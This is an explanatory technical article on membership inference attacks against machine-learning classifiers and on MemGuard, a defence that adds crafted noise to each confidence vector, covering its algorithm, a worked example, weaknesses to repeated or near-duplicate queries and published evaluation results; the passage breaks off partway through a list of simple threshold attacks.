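# Adversarial noise crafted for each record as a defence against membership inference, and its computing cost on small devices

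## Membership inference and the idea of altering each answer

In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to determine whether a given record was used to train a machine learning model, called the target model. The attacker already has the record, such as a patient's file, and can query the model. Records in the training data are called members, and all others are non-members.

One family of defences alters the trained model's answers without changing the model itself. For every query, the defender computes per-record noise, which is fitted to that one answer and meant to mislead the attacker. The best-known example is *MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019). Computing the noise for every query may be easy for a server but hard for a phone or a sensor.

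### What membership reveals

*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. Researchers train a model on cancer patients to learn how a patient's morphological data (measurements of form and structure) relate to the response to some drug. An attacker has one person's measurements and can query the model. The model predicts only the drug response, but everyone in its training data had cancer, so an attacker who can establish that the person was in that data also learns that the person had cancer.

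This harm differs from what a model reveals about people in general. Suppose a medical model shows that a visible trait is associated with a genetic disease. Anyone can then make a guess about the genes of a stranger with that trait, whether or not the stranger's data was in the training set. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, point out that the maker of a model that generalises cannot prevent this. Membership inference concerns only the extra risk that people take by letting someone train on their data.

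The attack works because most classifiers return more than a verdict. Say the drug model chooses between full response, partial response and no response. The network first computes a raw score for each class; these scores are the logits, z₁, z₂ and z₃. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The resulting list is the confidence vector. Logits of (5, 2, 1) give (0.936, 0.047, 0.017), and logits of (3, 2, 1) give (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). Both vectors predict a full response, but the first does so with much more confidence. Training raises the probability of the right class on the training records. An overfitted model, which fits those records better than new ones from the same population, therefore tends to produce vectors like the first for members and like the second for non-members.

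Shokri and colleagues measured how closely the leak follows overfitting, using models they trained through Google's commercial prediction service. With shopping records in 100 classes, the model classified 99.9% of its training records correctly but only 65.9% of new ones. The attack's precision, the share of records it labelled as members that were in the training set, was 93.5%. With shopping records in two classes, accuracy on new records rose to 98.4% and the attack's precision fell to 50.5%, about what guessing would achieve. On records of Texas hospital stays, where the model predicted a patient's main procedure, precision was above 70% for half of the 100 procedures and above 85% for more than 20.

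Overfitting is not the only cause of leakage. In the same experiments, the Google model leaked more than an Amazon model that was more overfitted. A small gap in accuracy between training data and new data can also accompany a much larger gap in confidence. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, trained image classifiers that scored 99.9% on their training images and 93.6% on new ones, but the average loss (minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right class) was 71 times higher on the new images.

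### How attackers use the answers

An attacker needs labelled examples to learn how a model responds to members of its training set, and the target model's owner will not supply them. Shokri and colleagues solved this problem with shadow models, which the attacker trains to imitate the target model using data of the same kind. Because the attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, they can query it with those records and with others, then label the answers "in" or "out". The attacker trains an attack classifier to tell the two groups apart and applies it to the target model's confidence vectors.

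Shokri and colleagues used 10 shadow models for the hospital data and 100 for images, with a separate attack classifier for each class. The attacker does not need real data. For the shopping records, they generated synthetic ones by searching for inputs that the target model classified with high confidence, which took about 156 queries per record. Precision fell only from 93.5% to 89.6%, although the attack found far fewer of the members. *ML-Leaks* (2018) reduced the number of shadow models to one. Many attacks still train a large number of them, and *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025) treats the computation required as a practical limit on the attacker.

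Threshold attacks don't need a learned classifier. The attacker labels a record a member if the model's highest confidence is above a cut-off, or if the loss or the entropy of the confidence vector is below a cut-off. The normalised entropy, −(1/log n) Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ for n classes, is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it spreads its confidence evenly; the two vectors above score 0.25 and 0.76. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that a confidence threshold, though crude, is nearly as accurate as a neural network.

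Label-only attacks use only the predicted class. The simplest one classifies every misclassified record as a non-member, and its accuracy is ½ + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2, or about 67% for the 100-class shopping model. Choquette-Choo and colleagues perturbed a record until its predicted class changed. Members tend to lie further from the boundary between classes, so a record that withstands more perturbation is more likely to be a member. Their attack matched attacks that read the full confidence vector, but it needed many more queries. This is a problem for a defence that changes the confidences and keeps the label.

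The likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, accounts for some records being harder to classify than others. A low loss on an easy record is weak evidence of membership, because a model would have got it right anyway. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, train shadow models both with and without the record. They take each model's confidence p in the right class, rescale it as φ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), and fit one normal curve to the models that had the record and another to those that did not. The attack divides the likelihood of the target model's φ(p) under the first curve by its likelihood under the second, and classifies the record as a member if the ratio is above a chosen cut-off. An offline version needs less computation because it fits only the curve for models without the record, and the attacker can train those models before knowing which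 record to target. The full attack typically takes 256 shadow models, and Jebreel and Sánchez still regard it as the strongest available to an attacker who can train that many.

### Two yardsticks

Attack accuracy is the share of correct verdicts on a balanced set, half members and half non-members, so guessing scores 50%. It is easy to understand, and much of the literature reports little else. Carlini and colleagues argue that it is the wrong measure. They compare an attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses on the rest with one that is right 50.05% of the time about everybody. Both have the same accuracy, although the first exposes some people completely and the second is useless.

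They recommend the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which is the share of members an attack identifies when its cut-off is strict enough to mislabel only, say, 0.1% of non-members as members. The two measures can give very different results. Their figures below are for classifiers that sort small photographs into 10 classes (CIFAR-10) or 100 classes (CIFAR-100).

| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Members caught at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Members caught at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-100 |
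|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the loss | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack classifier from shadow models | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

The loss-threshold attack has respectable accuracy but identifies no members at the strict setting. Carlini and colleagues looked at the 1% of CIFAR-10 images with the lowest loss, which the attack rates most likely to be members, and found that it was right 48% of the time. It was right every time on the 1% with the highest loss. In effect it detects non-members, which is of little use to someone trying to find out whether a patient's record was in the training data.

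False positives matter even more outside the laboratory, where members are usually rare. Suppose 1% of the people an attacker might ask about were in the training data. An attack that flags 60% of members and 40% of non-members has 60% accuracy on a balanced set, but by Bayes' rule only about 1.5% of the people it flags would be members. With LiRA's CIFAR-10 figures from the table, about 46% of those flagged would be members. An attack accuracy near 50% is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, since a few members may still be easy to identify.

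### Turning an attack into a defence

Per-record noise relies on a weakness that most classifiers share. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that a barely visible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. They called such altered inputs adversarial examples. In an example from *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), an altered picture of a panda still looks like the same panda to a person, but the network classifies it as another animal. Random noise is much less effective than crafted noise. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits, so strong that the digits were hardly readable, the classifier still got 51% of them right. Crafted noise about one sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero.

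Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offer an explanation that needs only a linear model. Such a model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Change every input by a tiny amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, and the changes all pull the same way: the total moves by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. Random changes mostly cancel out. For a neural network they compute the direction from the gradient of the loss J with respect to the input x, so that the noise is

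η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

which takes a single backward pass through the network. (This ε caps the change to each input. MemGuard uses the same letter for its distortion budget, the largest expected change to the confidence vector as a whole.) The argument leans on long inputs, where many tiny changes can add up. A confidence vector has one entry per class, often ten or a hundred, so there is less room to hide the noise, and a defender has to watch its size.

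Crafting noise against a classifier is easiest for someone who has that classifier, and a defender does not have the attacker's. Transferability makes the approach possible, because noise that fools one classifier often fools another that was trained separately, even on different data. Szegedy and colleagues crafted digits that one model always misclassified and fed them to other models, whose error rates ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair. Noise crafted against a linear classifier carried over almost perfectly to a similar linear classifier, while noise crafted against one small neural network caused only 6.6% errors on a slightly larger one. A defender who relies on transfer therefore assumes that the attacker's classifier resembles the defender's own.

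Jia and Gong (2018), in *AttriGuard*, were the first to use adversarial examples to protect privacy. They defended against attribute inference, where an attacker uses a classifier to guess a private fact about someone from public data. In their experiments, the attacker tried to guess the city where people lived from their ratings of apps on Google Play. Earlier defences that held against the best possible attack needed computation that grew exponentially with the length of the data. Jia and Gong instead tried to fool the attacker's classifier. The defender trains its own classifier for the same task and finds, for each possible city, the smallest change to the ratings that would make this classifier predict that city. It then picks one of these changes at random, with probabilities chosen to push the attacker towards random guessing while keeping the damage to the ratings within a limit.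 Changing at most four ratings per person on average cut the attacker's accuracy by 75%.

*Defending against Machine Learning based Inference Attacks via Adversarial Examples* (Jia and Gong, 2019) describes a general pattern in which an attacker uses a classifier to infer private information from something observable. In membership inference, the attacker uses the confidence vector to infer whether a record was in the training data. In MemGuard, the defender uses a defence classifier as a stand-in for the unknown attack classifier, and adds noise to the confidence vector until the defence classifier can do no better than random guessing. The noise must never change the predicted class, the altered vector must still be a set of probabilities, and the expected change must stay within the distortion budget.

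### Changing the training or changing the answer

MemGuard is an inference-time defence, meaning it alters a model's answers after training has finished. A training-time defence changes how the model learns, so that its ordinary answers leak less. Examples include measures against overfitting and training with differential privacy, which mathematically bounds how much any one record can affect the result. Choquette-Choo and colleagues divide the field differently, into defences that reduce overfitting and defences that mask the signal in the confidences. Masking can happen during training or at inference, since an owner can also train a model to produce confidences that defeat a particular attack.

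An inference-time defence suits a model already in service because it needs no retraining and leaves the accuracy of the predicted labels unchanged. But the underlying model still responds differently to members, so the defence has to hide that difference at every query. A training-time defence adds computation only during training and often lowers accuracy, though not always. When Jebreel and Sánchez trained their CIFAR-10 classifier with stronger measures against overfitting, the share of members that LiRA identified at a 0.1% false positive rate fell from 10.3% to 2.7%, and accuracy on new images rose slightly.

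### Which devices count as constrained

The computation needed for each query matters more when the model runs outside a data centre. Duddu, Boutet and Shejwalkar (2020), in *Towards Privacy Aware Deep Learning for Embedded Systems*, describe wearable health monitors that run a network trained on many patients' data. Running the network on the device keeps the wearer's own readings private, but it doesn't protect the patients in the training set, because anyone who can query the device can test whether a particular patient's data was used.

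"Constrained device" strictly means hardware whose design is dictated by tight limits on memory, speed and energy. Bormann (2026), in *Terminology for Constrained-Node Networks*, reserves the term for microcontrollers and similar devices, but it makes sense to use it more broadly here because the computing demands of per-record noise are also worth examining on single-board computers and phones. A typical microcontroller has about 128 KB of RAM and 1 MB of flash storage, according to *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025). *From Compression to Deployment* (2026) runs networks on even smaller hardware, including an Arduino Uno with 2 KB of RAM and a chip with 512 bytes and no hardware for multiplication. Bormann lists the Raspberry Pi, the usual single-board computer, at 0.5 to 1 GiB of RAM and smartphones at 1 to 4 GiB, so even the smallest of these has about four thousand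 times as much RAM as the typical microcontroller. On a microcontroller, the program must fit in flash and its working memory in RAM, or the application does not run at all, according to *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (2026). A defence classifier has to share the flash and RAM with the model it protects.

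## How to compute the noise for one record

MemGuard trains a defence classifier in advance, then runs two phases of computation for every query. Phase I searches for a small change to the confidence vector that makes the classifier give member and non-member about equal probability. Phase II applies that change with a probability that depends on the distortion budget ε.

Below, s is the confidence vector and z is the vector of logits, so s = softmax(z). The noise is r, and the user receives either s or s + r. The distortion d is the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of s and s + r. It can range from 0 to 2, because classes can lose at most 1 in total probability, and other classes must gain the same amount.

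### Training the defence classifier

The defence classifier takes a confidence vector s and outputs g(s), an estimate of the probability that the record is a member. It classifies the record as a member when g(s) is above 0.5. An attacker has to build shadow models to get labelled examples, but the defender owns the target model and knows which records it was trained on. The defender runs those records through the model and labels the resulting vectors "member", then runs records that weren't used in training and labels their vectors "non-member".

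Jia and colleagues used 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members for each of two datasets: Location, which lists the places people visited, and CH-MNIST, which holds images of tissue from patients with colorectal cancer. For the Texas hospital stays they used 10,000 of each. A defender with no records to spare can synthesise non-members from the training data. Their standard defence classifier is a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 neurons, which they trained for 400 passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.001. The network computes a raw score h, and the sigmoid function turns it into a probability:

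g(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−h(s)))

So g is 0.5 exactly when h is 0. The vectors where h is 0 form the boundary between the two verdicts, and the goal of Phase I is to move s onto it.

MemGuard uses the membership labels only during training. When a query arrives, it computes the noise from the confidence vector alone, so a member whose vector looks like a non-member's is treated as a non-member. The noise therefore lowers the confidence of vectors that look like members' and raises the confidence of vectors that look like non-members'.

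### Why the target is 0.5

Jia and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, so they rule out noise that only reverses the attacker's verdicts. Such noise would push every vector that looks like a member's across the boundary, and every other vector across it the opposite way. An attacker who knew nothing of the defence would then be wrong most of the time, but one who knew of it could reverse each verdict again and be right as often as before.

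Another option is to push every vector towards the same verdict, such as "non-member", so that the attacker would gain nothing by reversing the verdicts. But some vectors lie so far from the boundary that moving them across it would break the limits on distortion.

MemGuard instead tries to make the defence classifier guess. The defender draws a noise vector n at random from some distribution and chooses that distribution to minimise

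| E[g(s + n)] − 0.5 |

where E is the average over the random draws. In this notation, the three constraints on the noise are:

- The largest entry of s + n belongs to the same class as the largest entry of s.
- Every entry of s + n is at least 0, and the entries sum to 1.
- The average distortion, E[d(s, s + n)], is at most ε.

In this form the problem is too hard to solve for each query, because the distribution could spread over infinitely many noise vectors. Jia and colleagues simplify it by sorting the noise vectors into those that bring g to exactly 0.5 and those that don't, and keeping only the smallest vector from each group. In the second group the smallest is no noise at all. This leaves two options, adding r or adding nothing, and the only remaining choice is how often to do each. (If g(s) is already 0.5, MemGuard returns s unaltered.)

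AttriGuard, the earlier defence for app ratings, also picks its noise at random. A further reason in that case, according to Jia and Gong, is that the defender doesn't know the person's true city and so can't tell whether a particular change has misled the classifier.

### Phase I: finding the noise

Phase I searches for the r with the smallest distortion that satisfies g(s + r) = 0.5, keeps the predicted label and leaves a valid set of probabilities. Standard methods for making adversarial examples don't enforce the last two conditions. As a crude baseline, Jia and colleagues draw random probability vectors and swap the largest entry into the predicted class, but a random vector isn't chosen to be close to s or to lie on the boundary.

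Their own method starts with a change of variables. Instead of adding noise to the probabilities, the algorithm adds a vector e to the logits and recomputes the softmax:

s + r = softmax(z + e)

Whatever e is, the softmax function returns positive numbers that sum to one, so the search can range freely over e and two of the constraints take care of themselves. The other conditions become penalties in a single loss:

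L = L₁ + c₂·L₂ + c₃·L₃

L₁ = |h(softmax(z + e))|

L₂ = max(0, largest rival logit − logit of the predicted class), both taken from z + e

L₃ = d(softmax(z), softmax(z + e))

L₁ measures how far the altered vector is from the boundary. L₂ is zero if the originally predicted class still leads, and otherwise equals the amount by which it trails. L₃ is the distortion. The constants c₂ and c₃ weight L₂ and L₃ relative to L₁.

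The search starts at e = 0 and goes downhill. At each step the algorithm computes the gradient u of L with respect to e, divides it by its own length, and moves a fixed distance β against it:

e ← e − β · u / ‖u‖

Dividing the gradient by its length makes every step cover the same distance in logit space. This matters because the softmax function flattens out at high confidence. When the top class has a probability of 0.9999, a small change to the logits barely affects the output, so the raw gradient is tiny. The gradient passes through the defence classifier and the softmax function but not through the target model, which runs only once per query.

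Before each further step, the algorithm checks whether the predicted label is still the original one and whether h has changed sign. When both are true, the altered vector has just crossed the boundary and should still be close to it, because the steps are short. The round then ends in success. If the algorithm reaches its step limit first, the round fails.

A successful e may still distort s more than necessary, so an outer loop looks for a smaller distortion. After each successful round, the algorithm multiplies c₃ by 10 to penalise distortion more heavily, resets e to zero and searches again. Eventually c₃ is so large that the search stays too close to s to succeed, and the algorithm returns the e from the last successful round.

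The published settings are a limit of 300 steps, β = 0.1, c₂ = 10 and a starting value of 0.1 for c₃. Jia and colleagues found that the choice of c₂ made almost no difference when they searched over c₃, because L₂ is zero by the time a search succeeds. The defence worked less well when they instead fixed c₃ at 1 and searched over c₂. Raising the step limit above some threshold changed nothing.

The printed pseudocode contains an error. Jia and colleagues note in a comment that a failed round returns the vector from the previous round, but the code overwrites the saved copy with zeros at the start of every round. Implemented as printed, it would always return zero noise. Saving the old e before resetting it fixes the problem.

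The pseudocode also sets no upper limit on c₃, and without one the outer loop never ends for some records. The distortion is at its minimum at e = 0, where the usual software libraries assign it a slope of zero, so the first step is the same however large c₃ is. If that step alone takes a record across the boundary, every round succeeds and the loop continues.

### A worked example

Take the drug-response model with its three classes, and suppose that one patient's record produces the logits (3, 0.5, 0). The confidence vector is about (0.88, 0.07, 0.04). In place of a trained defence classifier, use a toy one that looks only at the probability of the top class, s₁:

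h(s) = 10 · (s₁ − 0.6)

This toy classifier classifies any record with a top probability above 0.6 as a member. Here h is 2.83 and g is 0.94, so the record looks very much like a member. The first round of Phase I, with c₃ = 0.1, goes as follows.

| Step | Altered vector | g | Distortion d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.88, 0.07, 0.04) | 0.94 | 0 |
| 5 | (0.80, 0.13, 0.07) | 0.88 | 0.16 |
| 10 | (0.69, 0.21, 0.10) | 0.70 | 0.39 |
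| 13 | (0.60, 0.28, 0.12) | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 14 | (0.57, 0.30, 0.13) | 0.43 | 0.63 |

After step 13 the top probability is 0.6005, which is almost on the boundary. But h is still slightly positive, and the algorithm stops only when its sign changes, so it takes one more step and overshoots. That step adds about 0.06 to the distortion and leaves g at 0.43. Shorter steps would reduce the overshoot, but the search would need more of them. With β = 0.01, this record would take roughly 130 steps. For a record with logits (10, 0.5, 0), which needs between 60 and 70 steps at the published setting, the search would reach the step limit and fail.

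The second round, with c₃ = 1, takes the same 14 steps and ends at the same vector. In this toy case, a small fall in s₁ lowers L₁ by 10 times as much and raises the distortion by twice as much, since the lost probability moves to the other two classes. The net slope of the loss is therefore 10 − 2c₃, which is 9.8 in the first round and 8 in the second. Both slopes are positive, so both rounds lower s₁, and the size of the slope does not affect the steps because the algorithm normalises them.

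In the third round c₃ is 10 and the slope is −10. Any move towards the boundary now adds more to the loss through distortion than it removes through L₁. The first step still goes towards the boundary, because the distortion has no slope at the starting point, but the next step goes back. The search stays near the original vector until the counter reaches 300. The round fails, so Phase I returns the result of the second round.

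The algorithm takes 14 + 14 + 299 = 327 steps, of which only the first 14 were useful. The last round has 299 steps because the counter starts at one and the limit is 300. A real defence classifier responds to all the entries of the vector, so a larger c₃ can steer the search along a different and shorter path, and the repeated rounds may then be useful. In either case, the algorithm is designed to end with a failing round, which is how it detects that c₃ has become too large.

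### Phase II: deciding whether to add it

Phase I pays no attention to the budget. In the example it produces noise with a distortion of 0.63, and the model's owner may have set ε at 0.3. MemGuard resolves this by adding the noise only some of the time. The probability of adding it is

p = min(ε / d, 1)

which keeps the average distortion, p·d, within the budget. There is one exception. If the altered vector is no closer to g = 0.5 than the original was, p is 0 and MemGuard returns s. This happens with records that start near the boundary. If the top probability is 0.61, the toy classifier gives g = 0.52, and a single step would carry it to about 0.45, which is worse. The exception also covers a record for which even the first round of Phase I fails. Then r is zero and there is nothing to add.

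For the example, ε = 0.3 gives p = 0.3 / 0.63 = 0.48. The user receives the altered vector with probability 0.48 and the true one with probability 0.52, so the expected value of g is

0.48 × 0.43 + 0.52 × 0.94 = 0.70

The budget keeps this well short of the target of 0.5. Stopping exactly on the boundary would not have helped, because d would have been 0.57 and p 0.53, with an expected g of 0.71.

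| Budget ε | Probability p of adding the noise | Expected g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 0.7 or more | 1 | 0.43 |

The last row shows a small flaw in the formula for p. The search overshoots the boundary, so adding the noise every time brings the expected g below 0.5. Adding it 86% of the time would give exactly 0.5. The formula is the best choice only if g(s + r) is 0.5 or on the same side of 0.5 as g(s). Phase I approximates this condition but doesn't ensure it. The error is minor when the steps are short.

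More seriously, the budget gives the least protection to the records that look most like members. Each record gets the same ε, but a vector far from the boundary needs more distortion to reach it, so p is lower. A record with a top probability of 0.99 starts at g = 0.98, and with ε = 0.3 its expected g stays at about 0.8. A record with a top probability of 0.50 starts at g = 0.27. Raising its top probability just past 0.60 takes a distortion of less than 0.3, so MemGuard adds the noise every time. The owner would have to choose a larger ε to protect the most member-like records as well.

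Even when the expected g is 0.5, an answer can reveal information about membership, because the attacker sees a single vector, which is either the true s or an altered vector that Phase I has placed next to the boundary. If g is far from 0.5 for that vector, the attacker can tell that it is unaltered and take it at face value. The attacker doesn't have g but may have trained a similar classifier, and MemGuard depends on the two being similar, since otherwise the noise would not transfer. For the example record with ε = 0.3, 52% of the possible draws leave the answer unprotected and recognisably unaltered. The problem shrinks as ε grows and disappears for records with p = 1.

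To set ε, Jia and colleagues suggest plotting the accuracy of several attack classifiers against the budget. The owner decides what accuracy is tolerable and takes the smallest ε at which every attack stays at or below it. The right value can differ between datasets. The procedure's reliability depends on which attacks the owner tries, and accuracy on a balanced set can hide a few records that an attacker identifies with near certainty. Given how p depends on d, these are likely to be records with very confident predictions, so it would be sensible to check p for individual training records as well as the average.

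### Repeated queries and one-time randomness

Phase II, as described so far, is vulnerable to repeated queries. If the defender made a fresh random draw for every query, an attacker could send the same record repeatedly and soon receive both the true vector and the altered one. Jia and colleagues explain how the attacker could tell them apart. The attacker can compute the distance d between the two vectors without knowing which is true. An attacker who also knows ε can then compute p = ε / d and identify the altered vector as the one that appears in a share p of the answers.

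In the worked example with ε = 0.1, the altered vector would make up only 16% of the answers, so after nine queries there would be a probability of over 99% that the more frequent vector is the true one. With ε = 0.3, the altered vector's share rises to 48%, and an attacker who only counts would need roughly 1,500 queries to be right 95% of the time. An attacker with a reasonable membership classifier doesn't need to count, because it is enough to see which of the two vectors is next to the boundary.

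Other kinds of random noise have the same weakness, because an attacker can average them away. Rahimian, Orekondy and Fritz (2020), in *Sampling Attacks*, studied a defence that adds fresh Gaussian noise to the logits at every query. They warn that an attacker could cancel the noise by asking about the same record many times, and that the owner has to restrict such queries. By their formula from differential privacy, the noise has to grow in proportion to the number of queries to keep the same privacy bound. *ADS-C* (2026), which presents a defence against copying a model through its answers, describes any defence that randomises per query as "invertible by repetition".

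MemGuard therefore makes the draw only once for each record, which Jia and colleagues call one-time randomness. The defender rounds every feature of the query to a coarser scale, computes a hash of the result (a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input), and uses the hash to seed a random number generator. The generator produces a number p′ between 0 and 1, and MemGuard adds the noise if p′ is less than p. The same query always leads to the same p′ and so to the same answer, without the defender having to store anything. The rounding is meant to stop an attacker from getting a new draw by changing the record very slightly.

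However, the draw is permanent. If the example record gets p′ = 0.8, MemGuard will return its true confidence vector for as long as the settings stay the same. Similarly, in *ADS-C*, the same inputs get a wrong label every time. This may be acceptable to a company that counts leaks across many records, but it leaves the patient whose record got 0.8 unprotected.

Jia and colleagues concede that the attacker can compute p′, since the hash function and the generator are public in their model. They argue that this doesn't help, because the attacker sees only one vector and so can't work out p, but p′ can be useful even without p. If p′ is 0.9 and ε is 0.3, MemGuard adds noise only when d is below about 0.33. An attacker who gets back a very confident vector for such a record therefore has one more reason to believe that the vector is unaltered. Mixing a secret value into the hash would prevent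 this particular inference with almost no extra computation.

*Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (Forough and Haddadi, 2025) presents a lighter defence called DynaNoise and says that, as with MemGuard, "repeated or highly similar queries" may let an attacker average out the noise. For identical queries to MemGuard this is wrong if the defender has implemented one-time randomness, because every query then gets the same answer and averaging doesn't change it. The paper cites Rahimian and colleagues, whose experiments tested noise during training, Gaussian noise on the logits and random changes to the label. None of these defences uses a seed taken from the record. The criticism applies in full to any version of MemGuard that leaves the seeding out.

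Their case is much stronger for highly similar queries. Rounding divides the range of each feature into cells, and two almost identical inputs get unrelated hashes if they fall on either side of a cell's edge. An image has thousands of pixel values, some of which are bound to lie near an edge. Yes-or-no features make the attack easier still. A Texas hospital record has more than 6,000 of them, and rounding can't hide the difference between 0 and 1, so flipping any one feature produces a new p′. The model's confidence vector will usually change very little. In the worked example, where p is 0.48, five such variants would give the attacker a 97% chance of getting at least one unaltered vector.

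The variants are useful only if the membership signal persists when a feature changes, and results from Rahimian and colleagues suggest that it does. Their attack uses only predicted labels. It makes 100 perturbed copies of each record and uses the share of copies given each label as a substitute for the confidence vector. They measured success as the probability that a random member ranks above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. On the Texas data, the best version flipped each feature with a probability of 0.5%, or about 30 features per copy, and scored 0.63, against 0.64 for an attack that used the full confidence vector. On the Location data, it flipped about seven of 446 features per copy and matched the full attack at 0.89. Changing one feature to get a new hash alters the record far less.

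One precedent is Diffix, a commercial system that sits between an analyst and a database of personal records and adds noise to every count it returns. To stop analysts from averaging out the noise by repeating a question, its designers seeded part of the noise with a hash of the query's conditions and a secret value, so that the same question always got the same noise. Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018), in *When the Signal is in the Noise*, got around this by rewording the question in logically equivalent ways, each of which drew new noise. Together with other flaws in the design, this let them infer a private attribute for at least 93% of the people in four real datasets, with accuracy above 93% and a median of 304 queries per person. A version of the attack limited to 32 queries per person still reached 91.7% accuracy on the 55.4% of people it targeted.

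The basic weakness is the same in both cases, since a hash identifies only the duplicates that its designer anticipated. The parallel isn't exact, because rewording a database query leaves the true answer unchanged, whereas changing a record alters the model's true answer a little. Diffix's noise also depended on which people matched the query, which gave the attackers additional information.

Coarser rounding would make MemGuard harder to attack in this way. Two different patients who fall into the same cell would share the random number p′ but still get their own noise and their own p, because the hash determines only p′. Coarser rounding can't help much with yes-or-no features, where the only way to do it is to leave some features out of the hash. Forough and Haddadi suggest storing noisy answers and returning them again. This gives identical queries the same answer, as the seed does,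 but it takes up memory. They also suggest limiting the number of queries per record and watching for suspiciously similar queries. These two measures address near-duplicates directly, but they require keeping a history of queries.

### What the guarantee covers

Jia and colleagues present MemGuard as the first defence against membership inference with a formal guarantee on utility. The predicted label never changes, because Phase I accepts only vectors that keep it. The answer is always a valid set of probabilities, because a softmax function produces it. The average distortion is at most ε, because Phase II sets p so that p·d can't exceed ε. All three parts of the guarantee hold for every record, however badly the defence classifier performs. The first may matter most in practice, because Jia and colleagues note that even a 1% loss in label accuracy may be intolerable in finance or healthcare.

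The distortion guarantee covers only the average over random draws, while one-time randomness gives each record a single draw. In the example, ε is 0.3, but each answer is either exact or off by 0.63, and repeating the query does not change it. When noise is added, a doctor who queries the drug model would read a 57% chance of a full response where the model had computed 88%. If the hospital prescribes only above 80%, the noise has changed the decision even though the label is the same. An owner whose users act on the probabilities should therefore check the largest d that Phase I produces as well as ε.

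MemGuard offers no corresponding guarantee on privacy. Unlike differential privacy, it sets no limit on what an attacker can learn from the answers, a point Forough and Haddadi make about MemGuard and several other defences, including their own. MemGuard aims to bring the expected g to 0.5 for the defender's own classifier, and as the example shows, the budget can prevent even that. How a different classifier will respond to the altered vectors depends on how well the noise transfers, which has to be tested.

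MemGuard never changes the labels, so the label-counting attack by Rahimian and colleagues would succeed just as often with it as without it. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found in experiments that MemGuard offered no protection against their label-only attacks.

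## How to test the protection, and where it fails

MemGuard chooses its noise to mislead the defender's own classifier, so the only way to find out whether it also misleads other attackers is to attack the defended model. In the first such tests, the accuracy of every attack fell to that of random guessing. In later tests, simpler attacks could still infer membership from the defended models, and on one dataset MemGuard had lowered the best attack's accuracy by only about five percentage points.

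### MemGuard's original results

Jia and colleagues divided each dataset into four separate sets of equal size. They trained the target model on the first set. The attacker used the second to build a shadow model and an attack classifier, and the defender used the third as non-members for the defence classifier. In the test, each attack had to distinguish members from the first set from an equal number of non-members from the fourth.

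All three target models were badly overfitted, which makes them easier to attack. The table gives their accuracy, followed by the accuracy of five attacks on the undefended models.

| | Location | Texas | CH-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, on training records | 100.0% | 99.98% | 99.0% |
| Model, on new records | 60.3% | 51.6% | 72.0% |
| Attack: neural network | 73.0% | 68.9% | 62.9% |
| Attack: random forest | 73.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |
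| Attack: neural network with inside knowledge | 81.1% | 74.0% | 58.4% |
| Attack: adversarial training | 64.6% | 68.3% | 63.3% |
| Attack: rounding | 72.9% | 69.2% | 63.0% |

The plain neural network and the random forest (a vote among many decision trees) both take the confidence vector as input, with its entries sorted by size. Jia and colleagues included the forest to check whether noise crafted against a neural network also works against a different kind of classifier. The attacker with inside knowledge knows 30% of the members and 30% of the non-members, and trains the attack classifier on them, giving it each record's class as well as its confidence vector.

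The last two attacks are adaptive, meaning the attacker knows about the defence and adjusts to it. The first uses adversarial training, which had the best record at the time for hardening a classifier against crafted noise. The attacker runs Phase I on the shadow model's answers and trains the attack classifier on both the true and the altered vectors. In the second, the attacker rounds every probability to one decimal place to try to erase the noise.

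With MemGuard, all of these attacks became less accurate as the distortion budget grew. On Location, they did no better than random guessing at an expected distortion of about 0.8, which means that the noise moves an average of 40 percentage points of probability from some classes to others. On CH-MNIST, the attack with inside knowledge fell to that level at about 0.3 and the others at about 0.7. Defence classifiers with two, three and four hidden layers protected Location about equally well against the neural network attack.

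But the attacks were weak. The simplest label-only attack, which classifies every misclassified record as a non-member, would be right 69.8% of the time on Location, 74.2% on Texas and 63.5% on CH-MNIST. On Texas and CH-MNIST, this rule is slightly more accurate than any attack in the table, even though those attacks were run without any defence. MemGuard can't reduce the rule's accuracy at any budget, because it never changes a predicted label.

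### Attacks that use the correct class

Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, tried this rule and three others against MemGuard. They trained target models of the same design on Location and Texas. Their attacker has no learned classifier and labels a record a member if it passes a single check:

- The correctness attack checks whether the model classifies the record correctly.
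- The confidence attack checks whether the probability of the correct class is above a cut-off.
- The entropy attack checks whether the entropy of the confidence vector is below a cut-off.
- The modified entropy attack does the same with a version of entropy that takes the correct class into account.

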